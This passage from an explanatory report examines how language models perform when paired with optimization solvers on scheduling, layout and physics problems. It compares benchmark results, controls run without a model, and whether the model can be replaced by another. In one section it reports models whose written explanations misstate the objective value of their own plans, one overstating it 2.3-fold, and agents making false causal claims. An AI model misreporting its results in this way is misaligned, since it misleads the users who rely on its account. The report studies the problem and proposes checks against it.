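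A model's settings can affect the result as much as the choice of model. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced feasible nurse rosters in 15.8 percent of cases in its standard mode and 86.0 percent in its thinking mode. In thinking mode, it also found an optimal schedule for 77.0 percent of the paper's job-shop problems. GPT-5.4's score of 3.7 percent on SCHEDBench, where models generally ran with default settings, may therefore greatly understate its ability.

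A second paper from August 2026 has the most direct comparison. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, used 300 of the same scheduling problems. Each model either wrote the schedule itself or wrote code for Google's CP-SAT solver. The gap is how much longer a feasible schedule takes than the best known one:

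| Model | Feasible, no solver | Feasible, solver code | Median gap, no solver | Median gap, solver code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 395.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% | 24.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules about as often without the solver as with it; the difference between 57.0 and 53.3 percent is within sampling error. But the schedules it wrote itself were typically more than a third longer than the best known, while those from the solver usually matched the best known. The median lengths behind this comparison cover different problems, because each median includes only feasible schedules.

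Qwen's feasible schedules were typically almost five times as long as the best known. An easy way to satisfy a job shop's constraints is to run one operation at a time, which leaves every other machine idle and could make schedules that long. Sharma and Sharma don't report whether Qwen did this, but the possibility shows why a count of feasible plans should be reported with a measure of their quality.

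A model can also write its own search algorithm instead of calling a solver. *FrontierOR* (2026) compared such algorithms with programs that use Gurobi. The models' algorithms usually ran, but they produced feasible, good solutions less reliably as the problems grew.

### Without the model

For RAC's job-shop test, Zheng and colleagues also ran a control without a language model. It submitted the jobs in the order of the input file and added no relations. In this control, the scheduling program produced a passing schedule in all 40 checks, which covered 20 of the 30 problems through both interfaces. With models, 260 of 270 runs passed, and nine of the ten failures came from Qwen3.6-27B.

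On those 20 problems, the solver alone met the test's standard. It evaluates up to 8,192 candidate schedules, so it can recover from a poor starting order. The high pass rate with RAC shows that models could give usable instructions to a capable scheduler, which is also how Zheng and colleagues interpret it, but it doesn't show that the instructions improved the schedules.

Comparing schedule lengths could show how much the language model contributes. In the published example, GPT-5.6-Sol added one relation, and the schedule shortened from 892 to 890 time units, the known optimum. This is a 0.2 percent improvement, and the control did not include this problem.

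The model's relations mattered much more on circuit boards. In the test with resized boards and components, the placement solver produced a valid board in 411 of 459 cases (89.5 percent) when it used the model's original relations, and in 212 (46.2 percent) without them. The gap is large, although the comparison somewhat favours the relations because it starts from the 153 of 234 layouts for which they had already worked.

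A job-shop file contains everything the scheduler needs, but a circuit board's files don't show which parts belong together.

PHACT's physics tasks include both situations. For an electrical filter, rearranging the cutoff formula given earlier gives the required resistance. A filter with a cutoff of 1,000 hertz and a capacitor of 100 nanofarads, for example, needs about 1,592 ohms. Vyas and Stoev wrote a short solver for this calculation and another for the chirp mass. Without a language model, these solvers produced correct answers for all seven filters and all seven chirp masses. The full system certified nine of its ten achievable goals in astrophysics and all ten in electronics, so the model did not improve accuracy there.

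Vyas and Stoev conclude that the model's contribution is that it can read requests in ordinary language and work in five unrelated fields without a separate solver for each. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't test it, because the solvers were given target values rather than sentences. Vyas and Stoev also didn't try random proposals in three of the fields, including drug formulation, where these might have done quite well because many designs are acceptable and the model's first one usually passed.

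AgenticTO provides stronger evidence that the language model is useful for reading briefs, since a conventional parser got only 9 of 50 right. But the model's advantage depends on how much work went into the parser, and a firm whose requests all follow one template could write a much better one.

The comparison with a person is the least developed. Yang and Wang estimated how long an expert would take to set up and release a typical part, by adding standard times for each keystroke, mouse movement and pause for thought:

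| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Writing a solver script | 480 seconds |
| Typing a structured specification | 208 seconds |
| Typing the brief for the assistant | 141 seconds |
| Using the graphical interface | 104 seconds |
| Pasting an existing brief into the assistant | 25 seconds |

By this estimate, the assistant saves time only if somebody has already written the brief. The figures are for error-free work and exclude the time spent waiting for the agent and the solver. Yang and Wang have not yet tested the system with real users. A useful trial would give engineers the same tools and briefs, with and without the agent, and measure their time and the number of correct specifications.

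### Choices that usually go unchecked

A gate compares the finished plan with a list of constraints, but the model also makes choices that such a list doesn't cover.

The objective is the most important of these. If the agent maximizes profit per machine hour instead of total profit, making two chairs and one table is as good as making 80 chairs and 40 tables, since both earn 18.9 an hour. The solver could return the smaller plan as "optimal", and it would satisfy every constraint while earning 170 instead of 6,800. The owner would notice that, but probably wouldn't notice an objective that left out delivery costs. Peran and colleagues list wrong objectives among the most common formulation errors, after errors in constraints, variable types and numbers. The gate can recalculate profit with the owner's formula. If the formula is in doubt, the system can solve the problem under each candidate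 objective and ask the owner which plan is better.

Most of the wrong specifications in the AgenticTO experiment came from default values for missing facts. Solving again with other plausible values shows which defaults matter. Suppose the owner doesn't mention machine hours and the agent assumes 400. If the best plan stays the same at 370 hours but changes at 350, the agent should ask whether 350 is realistic. Yang and Wang cite related work that similarly chooses questions by how much each interpretation would change the part's mechanical behaviour.

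Alternatives that the language model never proposed are harder to detect, because the solver's proof covers only the options in the specification. The workshop's best plan leaves 40 machine hours idle. Renting them out at 10 an hour would add 400 to the profit, but the solver can't find this option if the specification has no variable for it. There is little direct evidence on how often language models omit useful options. One example is the shipping model described earlier, which allowed only direct shipments of medicines and so missed cheaper detours. To test for such gaps, experienced planners could list their options before seeing the specification. The missing ones would then be added as variables and the problem solved again, and any improvement in the objective would measure the effect of the omissions.

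The model may also decide which rules are relevant. In ConstraintBench's vehicle-routing problems, models violated customers' delivery times more often than any other constraint, although the text stated them. In its investment problems, models often neglected minimum holdings for certain groups of assets. A gate can guard against this by testing every rule whose written conditions match the case, whether or not the model selected it. Sharma and Sharma's SCHEDBench tests models by renaming, rephrasing and reordering the parts of a problem, which should make no difference to the result. Reordering the constraints had the clearest effect on the violations in the models' schedules. The same test would work on specifications written for a solver.

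The explanation given to the user can be wrong even if the plan is right. On 20 to 34 of ConstraintBench's 200 tasks, depending on the model, the objective value in the model's response differed from the value its decisions produced. For one correct assignment, the value in GPT-5.2-pro's response was 2.3 times the true value. Software can prevent this error by inserting the calculated figures into the explanation.

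Statements about causes need a different test, which is to change the problem and solve it again. Suppose the agent writes that machine time limits the workshop's profit. If that were true, adding an hour of machine time would raise the profit. The profit stays at 6,800, so the statement is false. This test works for any claim about what would happen if a number or a rule changed, but not for a claim about why the owner wanted a rule.

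### Is the model a replaceable interface?

One view is that the result comes mainly from the solver, and that the language model is an interface that a firm can replace with another model. The job-shop control and the closed-form solvers support this view. So does the second part of Sharma and Sharma's solver experiment, in which small models wrote in SDDL, a scheduling language with seven kinds of statement. For example, one kind declares a task with its machine and duration, and another requires one task to come before a second. A fixed program then translates these statements into a full specification for CP-SAT.

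With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B produced feasible schedules for 55.3 percent of the problems, up from 21.7 percent when it wrote solver code. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well writing solver code, at 56.7 percent. Sharma and Sharma did not test the large models with SDDL, so they might improve with it too.

But models are interchangeable only if they are good enough for the task. Feasibility with SDDL ranged from 15.0 to 55.3 percent across the four small models tested. In PHACT's tests on impossible goals, Llama 3.1 8B ended all 25 runs without reaching a verdict.

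The opposing view is that stating the problem is the hard part and that models increasingly do it. In the scheduling experiment, the best result with a solver was only 56.7 percent, even though the problem descriptions were complete. When the solver approach did produce a feasible schedule, it usually matched the best known one, which suggests that the difficulty lay mostly in writing a correct program. Until recently, a specialist had to do this work for every new kind of problem. The improvement on industrial benchmarks since GPT-4o shows that models now do more of it.

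These views conflict less than they seem to, because a step can be difficult even when several models can perform it. Which view fits a firm depends largely on how much its requests vary. A form and a solver are enough if the workshop's owner asks the same question every month with new numbers. But if the owner asks about a late delivery one month and a new product the next, the form soon fails and most of the value lies in interpreting the request.

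Models are also getting better at search. Jeon and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters that can erase and refill any part of a draft answer. It found optimal schedules for 80.2 percent of their job-shop problems without a solver, but it does not prove that a given schedule is optimal.

Even a model that could solve such problems directly might do better to build a tool. Peran and colleagues point out that a reusable program costs more to write at first, but each later use needs no call to a language model. The workshop could have a model write the form and the specification once, have the owner check them carefully, and then run them every month. The model would have done most of the work of building the system but would contribute nothing more to each month's plan. To see whether this is worthwhile, the workshop could collect its requests for a few months and count how many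 the form could have handled.
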